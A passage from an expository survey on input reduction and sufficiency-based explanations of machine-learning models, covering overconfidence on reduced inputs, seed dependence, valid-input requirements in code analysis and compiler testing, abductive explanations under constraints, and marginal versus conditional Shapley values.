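People also found the new versions easier to answer. Human F1 on SQuAD rose from 31.7 to 51.6, and accuracy on VQA rose from 40.6% to 51.9%. The gains on SNLI were small, and accuracy on the "neither" class fell by two points. Length does not explain all of the improvement, although longer fragments do give people more information. On SQuAD, workers preferred the reduced question to a random one of the same length 62.8% of the time, up from 53.7%.

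As a control, Feng and colleagues repeated the training with randomly shortened inputs of the same lengths as the reduced ones. This neither raised accuracy nor made the reduced inputs longer, so training on short, broken text was not enough. The models may already have been less confident on random fragments, leaving little for the training to correct. If so, they were overconfident on particular combinations of words rather than on nonsense in general.

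### Whether the new reduced inputs explain the old model

The extra training produces a different model. The new model's reduced input is "Spend Astor money on?", while "did" was enough for the old one. The two models have similar accuracy, but they could still reach their answers in different ways, so reducing a question with the new model cannot explain why the old model answered it as it did.

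The remedy is more useful to someone who can replace the old model, since the reduced inputs then describe the model in use. But longer reduced inputs don't prove that the new model uses more of each complete question. The training directly penalised confidence on very short fragments, so we should expect longer reduced inputs anyway. A model could avoid the penalty by learning to recognise broken text while treating complete questions exactly as before.

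A related experiment in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) shows that models can easily learn to recognise meaningless text. The researchers used RoBERTa, a Transformer trained on a large amount of general text before it was trained on specific tasks. They made sentences meaningless by shuffling, deleting or replacing words, and added "invalid" to the labels the model could choose. On MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to SNLI, the model identified 97% of the meaningless inputs, and its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only from 87.3% to 85.4%. Entropy training combined with a confidence threshold identified 89%, and a threshold alone identified 58%. These figures don't measure whether the model changed how it judges ordinary sentences.

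Counterfactual training, which teaches a model to give correct answers on inputs with parts missing, also changes the model. It therefore supports Feng and colleagues' claim that training can reduce a model's confidence on nonsensical reduced inputs, but it does not explain the original model's answers.

### Whether overconfidence is the right diagnosis

Stronger models did not produce more sensible fragments. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the SQuAD experiment with BERT and XLNet, two Transformers pretrained on general text. The questions shrank from an average of 11.5 tokens to 2.3 for BERT and 2.7 for XLNet. BERT was more confident on the reduced question than on the original in 85% of cases. About 40% of the reduced questions were empty, so in those cases the model could produce its answer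 from the passage alone.

Longpre and colleagues nevertheless dispute that overconfidence is the cause. Earlier research had found that pretrained models are better calibrated, meaning that their confidence is closer to how often they are right. If poor calibration caused the nonsensical fragments, these models' reduced questions should have been longer and clearer, but they were not. This is good evidence against poor calibration in general as the cause. Feng and colleagues, however, make the narrower claim that models have not learned to have low confidence on meaningless input, and a model can be well calibrated on ordinary questions without having learned that.

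Gupta and colleagues' results fit the narrower claim. When they deleted the least important half of the tokens, RoBERTa kept its original label between 69% and 83% of the time across five datasets, although crowd workers judged 86% of such texts incomprehensible. Three standard methods improved the model's calibration on MNLI, but reduced the share of labels that stayed the same after deletions and similar changes by at most 1.5 percentage points. Feng and colleagues had predicted that one common method would help little, because it rescales all of a model's confidence values together and so cannot single out the fragments.

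The standard by which the models are overconfident is also unclear. Input reduction keeps the answer unchanged, so if the original answer was right, the answer to the fragment is right too. In that case, confidence of 0.91 on "did" is too high only compared with what a person could justify from the fragment, not as a forecast of whether the answer is correct, and people may be missing information that the model can use.

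Longpre and colleagues suspect that the fragments contain such information, partly because of their results from applying the entropy remedy to BERT. Human F1 on reduced SQuAD questions rose from 41.6 to 60.7. Across models trained on six different datasets, the models' average F1 fell by 0.2 points on questions from the dataset each was trained on, but by 2.7 points on questions from other datasets. If confidence on the fragments were purely a fault, discouraging it should not have made the models worse. But the effect was uneven, as the model trained on SQuAD gained 3.1 points on passages with deliberately misleading sentences, while the one trained on SearchQA, a set of quiz-show questions, lost 4.0.

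Some reduced inputs do make sense. Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019), in *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, used BERT to classify the sentiment towards a particular item in restaurant and laptop reviews, and found that most of the reduced inputs they discuss were meaningful. One review said that the staff "should be a bit more friendly". The standard model wrongly classified this as positive, and its reduced input was "friendly". A version with extra training on restaurant reviews correctly classified it as negative, and its reduced input was "should". Both reduced inputs help to explain the predictions. But the discussion covers only eleven selected sentences, in a task where one word often determines the answer. Rietzler and colleagues also agree with Feng and colleagues that the method works only if the model's confidence is meaningful on unfamiliar input.

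### Missing information and current models

Research on large language models usually tests whether a model declines to answer, not how confident it is in a label. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) deleted everything before the final question in maths and science problems. Models often answered anyway, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. Across the whole benchmark, which includes other kinds of unanswerable question, two models with extra training in reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the models they were built from.

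The reasoning models' written reasoning included doubts, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't. Feng and colleagues' claim that a model "is not able to lower its confidence" is therefore too strong for these models. They could detect that something was missing, and they declined more often when instructions described when to decline. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may no longer hold.

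A prompt can also shrink without becoming nonsense, and the prompts that Alfageeh and colleagues reduced mostly kept their logical structure. With random variation turned off, four of the six models reproduced their original results in all ten further runs. But Mistral-Small-24B gave a complete answer to one of the two test requests in only one of ten runs, even though its reduced prompt had passed the repeat check during the search. Producing the right output once or twice is therefore a poor measure of a model's confidence.

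The clearest recent parallel comes from models that handle images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without supplying the images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy without the images. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess.

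Answering correctly without an image may not be a fault, although confidently describing an absent image plainly is. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For 2,190 of the 4,751 questions, at least one model answered correctly without the image. Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. The benefit of the image ranged from about one percentage point on a medical benchmark to 77 points on questions about documents, so the text alone was much more informative for some questions than for others.

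Removing the whole image can also make a model give the same answer to every question. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), the model LLaVA answered 94% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly with intact images and 78% with heavily blacked-out ones. With no image, it answered "no" to all of them and scored 50%. Input reduction on such a model would have to keep part of the image to preserve a "yes", but could delete all of it and still preserve a "no".

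## The case that explanations need valid or familiar inputs

Three arguments favour restricting the inputs used in explanations. Each requires a different property, and none requires inputs to look natural. Hase and colleagues want inputs of a kind the model was trained on, Suneja and colleagues want programs that a bug-checking tool can analyse, and compiler testers want programs whose behaviour the language's standard defines.

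### Explanations that depend on the random seed

Ordinary training includes few shortened or masked inputs, so the training data do little to determine a model's outputs on them. Those outputs depend partly on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples, and on design choices such as the architecture. Hase and colleagues argue that an explanation built from such outputs is "socially misaligned", meaning that it gives people a different kind of information from what they expect.

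The term comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They studied text classifiers with two components, one that selects some of the words and one that chooses a label from those words alone. Readers take the selected words as the reason for the label, but the selector could have computed the label itself and encoded it in the positions of the words it selected. On IMDB film reviews, a separate network given only the positions of the selected words predicted one classifier's decisions 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not prove that the classifier used the positions, but its design allowed it to.

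Hase and colleagues suggest that people expect an explanation to reflect how the model has learned to treat features as evidence. Their example of a violation is a BERT model trained on a sentiment dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, the explanation method replaces it with the mask token and compares the two outputs:

importance of *w* = *f*(*w*) − *f*(MASK)

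Every input is a single word, so every explanation uses the same value of *f*(MASK). The dictionary has no entry for a mask, so the model had no example to learn that value from.

Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but *f*(MASK) is 0.40 in the first and 0.90 in the second. The importance of "superb" is then 0.58 in the first run and 0.08 in the second, although both models give the word the same probability. Input reduction would also remove "superb", the only word in the input, in the second run, where the label stays positive without it, but keep it in the first, where masking it changes the label.

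Hase and colleagues reject a simpler objection, which they trace to Hooker and colleagues. The objection is that when a model does worse after a deletion, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input is the cause. Hase and colleagues reply that for a single trained model there is no ambiguity, because replacing the features changed the output. Asking what would have happened if the masked inputs had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data. They therefore accept, as Rabin and colleagues do, that a deletion test establishes a fact about the model. They object to how readers interpret that fact, and this objection depends on an assumption about what readers expect.

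This argument requires inputs to be familiar, and natural inputs can be unfamiliar. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI with different seeds. On familiar kinds of sentence pair, the copies' accuracy ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Both sentences are ordinary English, but accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

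Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern in small language models. Copies of a model trained with different random seeds gave similar probabilities when the next word was common, but when it was rare, their probabilities differed more at the end of training than at the start. Larger models converged more in late training, but the largest one tested had only 410 million parameters, so the result may not hold for current models.

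### Whether the seed's influence is a problem

The seed also affects explanations of complete texts. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a Transformer for each task and compared copies with similar accuracy. Their explanation method traces a prediction back through the network to the words of the text. The copies' explanations were almost identical when the presence of one name determined the label, but when the label depended on that name being absent, an explanation's correlation with the average of the others was only about 0.7.

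In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) compared explanations from pairs of classifiers that differed only in the initial weights of their final layers. They took the top quarter of words in each explanation and measured overlap as the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. A gradient method that uses only the complete text gave an average overlap of 68% for two trained models and 69% when one model's final layers were untrained, so training those layers made almost no difference to the overlap. KernelSHAP, which removes words, gave 65% and 29% respectively. Removing words was therefore not the main source of instability here, and KernelSHAP was better at distinguishing a trained model from an untrained one.

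The seed can also legitimately affect an explanation. If one training run produces a cancer classifier that relies on rulers and another produces one that relies on the lesion, their explanations should differ. In the dictionary example, however, the value of *f*(MASK) changes the explanation of the label for "superb" even though the model doesn't use that value to produce the label.

The training data may also determine more of a model's response to unfamiliar inputs than Hase and colleagues suppose. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with inputs increasingly unlike the training data. On average, the outputs moved towards a constant, close to the best answer a model could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, this constant is the mix of labels in the training data. They found that unfamiliar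 inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the output depended mostly on the network's bias terms, the fixed numbers added at each layer. Training had set these to give an output near the constant when there was no signal.

If this held in the dictionary example and 60% of the entries were positive, *f*(MASK) would be near 0.60 for any seed. A word's importance would then be how far it moves the model's output from the base rate, which is a meaningful quantity that comes from the data.

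But Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs. Input reduction tends to find exceptions because it keeps only candidates that preserve the original label. The SQuAD model's confidence of 0.91 on "did" shows no sign of drifting towards a base rate, although the passage was intact. Only one of Kang and colleagues' eight datasets was text, and its unfamiliar inputs were real reviews, not sentences with words missing. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that the behaviour depends on the architecture. Outputs that must be probabilities cannot grow without limit, but other networks may extend their last linear trend.

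Another reply is to keep the inputs but change what the explanation claims. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that a classifier should first predict from the full text, then select some words and verify that they alone give the same prediction. This treats the words as evidence for the decision without implying that the model read only them. Input reduction already follows this order. If we claim only that certain features were enough once a mask had replaced the others, the seed's influence need not mislead anyone. But readers usually want to know why the model gave its original answer, which this claim doesn't explain.

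Hase and colleagues prefer to train the model on masked inputs, though they say they cannot guarantee that this removes the seed's influence.

### Reduced code that a tool can check

Suneja and colleagues wanted to know whether vulnerability detectors respond to the vulnerability itself or to something that happens to accompany it. To find out by deleting parts of a program, they had to check whether each reduced program was still vulnerable, which they couldn't do if the remaining tokens no longer formed a program.

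Their method, called prediction-preserving input minimisation, runs delta debugging with an oracle that accepts a candidate only if it meets three conditions:

1. The candidate is a valid program that compiles.
2. The network still labels it vulnerable.
3. It contains either the original bug or no bug at all.

The third condition prevents a deletion from creating a new bug that would justify the label. They checked for bugs with Infer, a tool that analyses code without running it. Where Infer's result did not match the bug recorded in the dataset, they checked whether the recorded buggy lines were still there.

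In one example, a loop copies 11 characters into a buffer with room for 10. The reduced program still declares the buffer and the text but lacks the line that does the copying. It can no longer overflow the buffer, yet the network still labels it vulnerable.

To summarise such cases, Suneja and colleagues defined Signal-aware Recall. Recall is the share of vulnerable programs that a network detects. Write *TP* for the number it detects and *FN* for the number it misses, and let *TP′* count the detected programs whose reduced versions still contain the original bug. Then

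Recall = *TP* / (*TP* + *FN*)

Signal-aware Recall = *TP′* / (*TP* + *FN*)

Recall and Signal-aware Recall are equal if every reduced program keeps its bug. The table gives both as percentages, recall first, for three kinds of network.

| Dataset | Convolutional | Recurrent | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI, synthetic buffer overflows | 95.4 → 58.4 | 95.9 → 59.6 | 99.7 → 62.7 |
| Juliet, synthetic bugs of many types | 99.9 → 77.0 | 98.6 → 76.0 | 99.9 → 76.8 |
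| GitHub, code from real projects | 54.9 → 46.2 | 61.8 → 52.4 | 69.8 → 60.8 |

Suneja and colleagues' summary of this, a fall from the high 90s to below 60, describes only the convolutional and recurrent networks on s-bAbI. On the GitHub code, 84% to 87% of the detected programs kept their bugs, compared with 61% to 63% on s-bAbI. The better result on GitHub may be partly an artefact of compilation failures, which stopped 13% of the programs detected by the convolutional network from shrinking at all. Those programs still contained their bugs, so they presumably counted in the network's favour.

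The three networks mostly agreed on which synthetic programs they detected and on which of these kept their bugs. Suneja and colleagues take this as a sign that all three had learned the same quirks of the data. The search may also have contributed to the agreement, since it tried deletions in the same order and applied the same compilation rule for each network.

Signal-aware Recall also has a problem that requiring valid inputs doesn't solve. A network that can flag a program without the bug may still have used the bug in the full program, as with Code2Vec and `setContentView`. Suneja and colleagues call their figure an upper bound on how far a network relies on the real signal, because a smaller reduced program might not contain the bug. The figure is an upper bound if relying on the bug means being unable to flag the program without it. If relying on the bug means using it when it is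 present, the true figure could be higher.

A defender of invalid inputs can also accept this argument but limit its scope. Suneja and colleagues needed valid code because they were asking whether the network had learned the right thing. They say their work does not identify what a model is learning. Rabin and colleagues asked which tokens were enough for a prediction, which can be checked against the network's output. Many tasks also lack a tool like Infer, and Suneja and colleagues point out that a perfect checker would remove the need for an AI detector.

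### Programs with undefined behaviour

Compiler testing shows why a program that compiles may still be useless as evidence. The C standard leaves some operations undefined, such as reading a variable before giving it a value, and a compiler may then produce code that does anything. In *Test-Case Reduction for C Compiler Bugs*, Regehr, Chen and colleagues (2012) describe how deletion can turn a good test into one of these programs. They start with this function:

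```
int main (void) {
  int x;
  x = 2;
  return x + 1;
}
```

Suppose compiler A correctly produces a program that returns 3, but a bug in compiler B makes its program return something else. The oracle checks whether the two results differ. If the search deletes `x = 2;`, they may still differ, so the oracle accepts the deletion. But `x` now has no defined value, so both results are allowed. The reduced program no longer shows a bug in B, and the search is likely to continue from it without returning to the original problem. On a common Linux system, the compilers GCC and Clang give different results for the shortened function.

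Regehr and colleagues built C-Reduce, a tool that shrinks C programs for bug reports. In *Design and Evolution of C-Reduce (Part 1)*, Regehr writes of undefined behaviour that C-Reduce "will almost certainly introduce it" unless the user guards against it. A compiler cannot detect all undefined behaviour, so the oracle supplied to C-Reduce can use separate analysis tools to screen it out. This requirement is stricter than parsing or compiling, because the C standard must also determine what the program should do.

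The validity requirement depends on the kind of bug. If a program crashes the compiler, Regehr and colleagues allow a weaker standard, because developers will usually fix the crash even if the program reads an uninitialised variable. A compiler shouldn't crash on any input, so the tester doesn't need to know what the program should have returned. Relaxing the requirement also makes the reduced programs smaller and the search faster.

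### Whether a model has a specification

A neural network has no equivalent of the C standard. Its software may require that a program can be parsed or limit the length of a text, but these rules only determine whether the network can run, not what the correct output is for an input such as "did".

The range of data a model was trained and tested on is perhaps the closest substitute. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) argue that most explanations should concern inputs on which the model is "at least putatively" qualified. They point out that on other inputs, models disagree even when they learned from the same data and perform equally well on a test set. Similarly, the two compilers can give different results for the shortened function without either being at fault.

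A model's training distribution is a much less precise test of validity than a language standard. C programmers can look up whether reading an uninitialised variable is allowed, but there is no such reference for whether a two-word film review lies within a model's training distribution. A standard also sets out what a compiler must do, whereas an input well within the training distribution only resembles what the model was trained on, and the model may still handle it poorly.

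The compiler analogy also applies to some claims about reduced inputs more than to others. Regehr and colleagues wanted to show that a compiler was wrong, which required a standard of correctness. Rabin and colleagues mostly want to describe what a network responds to, and undefined behaviour can help with that. For example, an engineer could learn a lot about how GCC allocates memory from the value it returns for an uninitialised variable. The analogy is a bigger problem for Feng and colleagues, because their charge of overconfidence also requires a standard of correctness.

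For language models, instructions can provide part of such a standard. If a developer tells a model to say when a question lacks information, a definite answer to a truncated question is a fault, however unfamiliar the question is. Some failures can be recognised without a detailed specification. A compiler crash is one example, and another is a model revealing a password in response to gibberish, even if nobody has specified how it should respond to gibberish.

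### Attributions that the data must support

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, require familiar inputs in their definition of feature attribution, a type of explanation that scores each feature's influence on a prediction. The definition assumes that the input being explained, the classifier's training data and the dataset used to build the explanation all come from the same probability distribution. A score is valid "if and only if it is supported by" that distribution. The method must build its explanation from the unmodified dataset, without using any out-of-distribution inputs.

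This rules out LIME, a popular method that generates random variations of an input, and the usual version of SHAP, which mixes feature values from different examples. By the same standard, a reduced input such as "did" would not count unless the data contained questions like it. A version of SHAP that retrains the classifier on every subset of features does satisfy the definition. But retraining produces a different model for each subset, so the results no longer describe only the original model, and Hase and colleagues' reply to Hooker and colleagues applies again.

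Li and Ting's own method, DFAX, avoids unfamiliar inputs by running the classifier only on the dataset. It groups the examples by predicted label. For each feature, it then calculates how common the input's value is among examples with the same predicted label as the input, minus how common it is among the rest.

As a result, DFAX can't separate a feature the classifier uses from one that is only correlated with it. Suppose a classifier approves loans on income alone, and most people with high incomes live in one district. DFAX gives living there a positive score because it is more common among approved applicants than rejected ones, even though the classifier doesn't use it. Two classifiers that make the same predictions on the dataset get the same explanation, even if one uses income and the other uses the district. To tell them apart, someone would have to test unusual combinations that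 the data may not contain, such as a low income in the wealthy district.

DFAX is only one method that satisfies the definition, but the difficulty is more general. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways of calculating a model's output when only the features in a set *S* are known:

marginal: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*x_S*, *X′*)]

conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X_S* = *x_S*]

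Here E denotes an average. The marginal version keeps the known features and fills in the others with reference values *X′*, even if the combination never occurs in the data. The conditional version averages only over cases that match the known features. Suppose a model outputs its first feature, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, and *x*₂ always equals *x*₁ in the data. When only *x*₂ is known, the marginal average doesn't depend on it, because the model doesn't use *x*₂. The conditional average equals *x*₂, because knowing *x*₂ reveals *x*₁. Keeping to familiar inputs can therefore credit a feature the model never uses. The two versions agree in general only when the features are independent.

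Li and Ting's definition is meant for understanding a model on the data it normally handles. They accept that LIME and the usual version of SHAP are meant for understanding a model's behaviour across all possible inputs, but they think this aim has "limited practical applications".

Deployed models receive strange inputs more often than that implies. Users send half-finished messages, cameras record partly covered scenes, and software cuts long documents to fit a limit. Developers also shorten inputs on purpose, as *LEANCODE* does to reduce the computation needed to run code models. Freiesleben and König accept that probing a model outside its data is useful for debugging and checking robustness.

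This reply does not justify every reduced input. A message cut off by accident is only one of many possible fragments, whereas input reduction may try hundreds and keep the few that preserve the model's output. Those few may never occur in ordinary use. They are more relevant to security, because an attacker who can query the model can run the same kind of search.

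## Which inputs an explanation is supposed to cover

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation describes. Rabin and colleagues treat a network as a function that gives an output for anything it can process, including broken code. Li and Ting want an explanation to describe a classifier only on the data it normally handles. Two models can give the same output for every input that occurs in practice and still be different functions, so an explanation can correctly describe a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs but not the whole function, or the reverse.

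### Three definitions of sufficiency

A reduced input identifies features that are enough for the model's output, but "enough" can mean different things, depending on what happens to the other features. Write *M* for the model, *x* for the input and *S* for the features kept. Let (*x_S*, *z*) be the mixed input that takes the features in *S* from *x* and the rest from another input *z*. Then *S* is sufficient

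- against a fixed baseline if *M*(*x_S*, *z*) = *M*(*x*) for one chosen *z*, such as all zeros or all mask tokens
- over all completions if *M*(*x_S*, *z*) = *M*(*x*) for every possible *z*
- over occurring inputs if *M*(*z*) = *M*(*x*) for every *z* in the data that has the same values as *x* on *S*.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, sort existing methods in much the same way, as background to training models that produce short sufficient subsets themselves. Their version of the last definition is probabilistic:

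Pr(*M*(*z*) = *M*(*x*) | *z_S* = *x_S*) ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *z* comes from a chosen distribution, and *δ* is the share of exceptions allowed. If *z* comes from the data distribution and *δ* is zero, this amounts to sufficiency over the inputs that occur.

Deleting words tests sufficiency against a fixed baseline, because the gaps are always left empty. The SQuAD model still gave its answer about Tesla when the question was reduced to "did", but it might not give that answer to every question about the passage that contains "did". The toy sentiment model's reduced input, "not bad", is also sufficient over all completions, but we know this only because we defined the model to output "positive" whenever both words occur.

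The stricter definitions are harder to check, because testing even one subset can involve a huge number of completions. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest sufficient subset for a common type of neural network is NP-complete even against a fixed baseline, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Finding it under the stricter definitions is probably harder still.

### A worked example

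Consider an alarm with three inputs, each 0 or 1. The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are readings from duplicate sensors, and *x*₃ is a separate warning signal. In the data, *x*₁ always equals *x*₂, so only four of the eight possible inputs occur: (0,0,0), (0,0,1), (1,1,0) and (1,1,1).

Model *g* outputs 1, which sounds the alarm, if *x*₃ = 1 or *x*₁ differs from *x*₂. For the input (1,1,0), *g* outputs 0 and the alarm stays silent. Which features are enough to keep it silent?

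| Definition | Minimal sufficient set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | none of the features | *g*(0,0,0) is also 0 |
| All completions | *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ | changing any one of them sounds the alarm |
| Occurring inputs | *x*₃ | *x*₃ = 0 leaves (0,0,0) and (1,1,0), and *g* is 0 for both |

The baseline result depends on the choice of baseline. The input (0,0,1) also occurs in the data, and using it as the baseline gives *x*₃ instead of the empty set.

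The result can also depend on the search. Suppose a search starts from (1,1,0) and replaces one feature at a time with zero. It can't replace *x*₁ or *x*₂, because the sensors would then disagree, but it can replace *x*₃, which is already zero. The search stops at *x*₁ and *x*₂. This result is 1-minimal, but it leaves out *x*₃, the only feature that affects the alarm on inputs that occur. Carter and colleagues' procedure, which continues until it has masked everything, would return nothing, because the fully masked input also gives 0.

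Checking only occurring inputs seems to give the best answer for *g*, but it does worse on the simpler model *f* = *x*₁, which copies the first sensor. For the same input, *f* = 1. The zero baseline and the check over all completions both give *x*₁ alone. Over occurring inputs, *x*₂ is 1 only when *x*₁ is 1, so either one is sufficient, even though *f* does not use *x*₂.

As with DFAX, a test that uses only the four inputs that occur cannot distinguish *f* from a model that depends only on *x*₂, or *g* from a model that copies *x*₃.

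Each definition therefore has a different kind of error. A fixed baseline makes the explanation depend on an arbitrary value. Checking all completions adds features to the explanation that matter only on inputs that never occur, while checking only inputs that occur can add features that the model ignores.

Allowing exceptions doesn't remove these problems. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) report in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that researchers turned to probabilistic definitions because guarantees over all completions often need too many features to explain much. But a probabilistic explanation can be empty simply because the output is common. For example, if *x*₃ = 1 in only 5% of the data, then *g* is 0 for 95% of inputs, and with *δ* = 0.1 the empty set is sufficient.

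Adding a feature can also make a set less sufficient. Suppose the chosen distribution treats *x*₁ and *x*₂ as independent, each equal to 1 in 10% of cases. If we fix only *x*₃ = 0, the sensors agree and the alarm stays silent with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If we also fix *x*₁ = 1, the sensors agree only when *x*₂ = 1, so the probability falls to 0.10. Bassan, Huang and Katz note that this behaviour makes it NP-hard, even when the model is a decision tree, to find a probabilistic sufficient set that contains no smaller sufficient set.

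### Abductive explanations and domain constraints

Researchers who use logic to explain models must also choose which inputs an explanation covers. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the model's output whatever values the other features take. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls such sets sufficient reasons and uses them to define when a decision is biased.

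The usual way to find a minimal sufficient set of features is a form of input minimisation with a much stricter oracle. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, describe it for boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The procedure drops one feature at a time, and a logic solver searches for a completion (a choice of values for the dropped features) that changes the label. If none exists, the feature stays out. The oracle is monotone because fixing more features leaves fewer completions to check, so a 1-minimal result contains no smaller sufficient set.

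The guarantee applies only to the label. Chagas and colleagues found that the lowest confidence among the completions was often far below the model's confidence on the original input. Also requiring a minimum confidence made the explanations only slightly longer.

Checking all completions means checking impossible ones too, such as a pregnant man. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, avoid this by treating a classifier as undefined on inputs that break known constraints. They require that two classifiers receive the same explanations if they agree on every possible input, even if they disagree on impossible ones. Explanations therefore depend only on how the classifier behaves on possible inputs, rather than on the whole function it computes.

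Gorji and Rubin give the example of a company whose classifier shortlists graduates by the courses they took. One student took probability and AI, but not logic. If the reason for shortlisting this student has to hold for every combination of courses, it includes all three facts. But the AI course requires probability, so a reason that only has to hold for possible combinations can leave probability out. They prove that every explanation found without constraints like this prerequisite contains one found with them, so adding constraints never makes the shortest explanation longer.

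Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, measured how much shorter explanations become. They extracted rules from training data automatically, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the status is married", and used them as constraints. They also studied contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could change the output if they took other values. On census data with income as the label, the smallest explanations had these average sizes:

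| Model | Sufficient, without rules | Sufficient, with rules | Contrastive, without rules | Contrastive, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 7.46 | 3.65 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Boosted trees | 5.02 | 2.84 | 1.10 | 2.13 |
| Neural network with binary weights | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |

The rules shorten sufficient explanations because there are fewer completions to check. They lengthen contrastive ones because they forbid some of the changes that flip the output. In one example, a model predicts a low income for a separated man recorded as "not in family". Changing his status to "married" flips the prediction, but the record would then describe a married man who is not in a family. Under the rules, the explanation has to change both fields. Similarly, changing *x*₁ alone would sound the alarm, but only by producing an input that never occurs.

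These results depend on the rules being true. Every extracted rule fitted the training data perfectly, but they were right only about 99% of the time on held-out data, so the method sometimes rules out inputs that do occur. Yu and colleagues' tool lists the rules behind each explanation, so readers can reject an explanation that relies on a false rule.

A shorter explanation may also reveal less about the model. Gorji and Rubin trained a decision tree to recognise wins for player X in noughts and crosses. On one board, X holds the whole top row. Once they added the rule that players take turns, one sufficient explanation for "X won" was that three particular squares are blank and a fourth contains an O. It includes none of X's squares. The explanation is correct for valid boards, because O cannot have won from such a position, but it depends heavily on the rules of the game. Adding the rule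 also increased the number of explanations for this board from 8 to 46.

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, call an explanation superfluous if it works only because its features determine the value of the feature the model uses, as *x*₂ does for *f*. They show that one input can have very many superfluous explanations. In a version of their example with eleven features, the model uses only the last one, which is 1 exactly when at least five of the other ten are 1. If all eleven are 1, any five of the first ten are enough to guarantee the output, so there are 252 superfluous explanations in addition to the one consisting of the feature the model uses.

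To fix this, they prefer explanations that cover more of the possible inputs. In the example, "the last feature is 1" covers every case that any group of five covers, and more, so it replaces all 252. But this doesn't help with *f*, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are always equal. "*x*₁ = 1" and "*x*₂ = 1" cover the same inputs, so coverage gives no reason to prefer the feature the model reads.

### True to the model or true to the data

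A similar dispute concerns Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. The method reveals the features to the model one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when it is revealed:

*φᵢ* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* is the set of features revealed before *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only those features are known. Researchers disagree about whether *v* should be the marginal average used in Sarpong and Commey's formulas, which ignores dependence between features, or the conditional average, which accounts for it. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional".

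The alarm example shows how far the two can differ. Suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₃ are independent in the data and each equals 1 half the time, with *x*₂ always equal to *x*₁. For the input (1,1,0), the Shapley values are:

| Model and version | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*, marginal | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| *f*, conditional | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| *g*, marginal | −1/24 | −1/24 | −10/24 |
| *g*, conditional | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

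Each row adds up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. This difference is 1/2 for *f* and −1/2 for *g*. In the conditional version, learning that *x*₂ = 1 before knowing *x*₁ raises the expected output of *f* from 1/2 to 1. If *x*₁ is already known, *x*₂ adds nothing. Each case arises in half the orders, so *x*₂ receives 1/4, although *f* does not use it. For *g*, the marginal version gives a little credit to the two sensors, which never disagree.

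Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the example of *f* to argue for the marginal version. They distinguish a real property, such as a person's income, from the number entered into the model. Income may be linked to many other properties, but changing the number in the income field doesn't change the numbers in the other fields. The entered numbers cause the output, so measuring the effect of one means setting it and leaving the others unchanged. This argument requires no assumptions about how the real properties affect each other.

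The problem they identify doesn't require a perfect correlation. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) repeats the example with features that only sometimes match. If *x*₂ equals *x*₁ in 90% of cases, the conditional version still gives *x*₂ a value of 0.2 when both are 1, and the marginal version still gives it zero.

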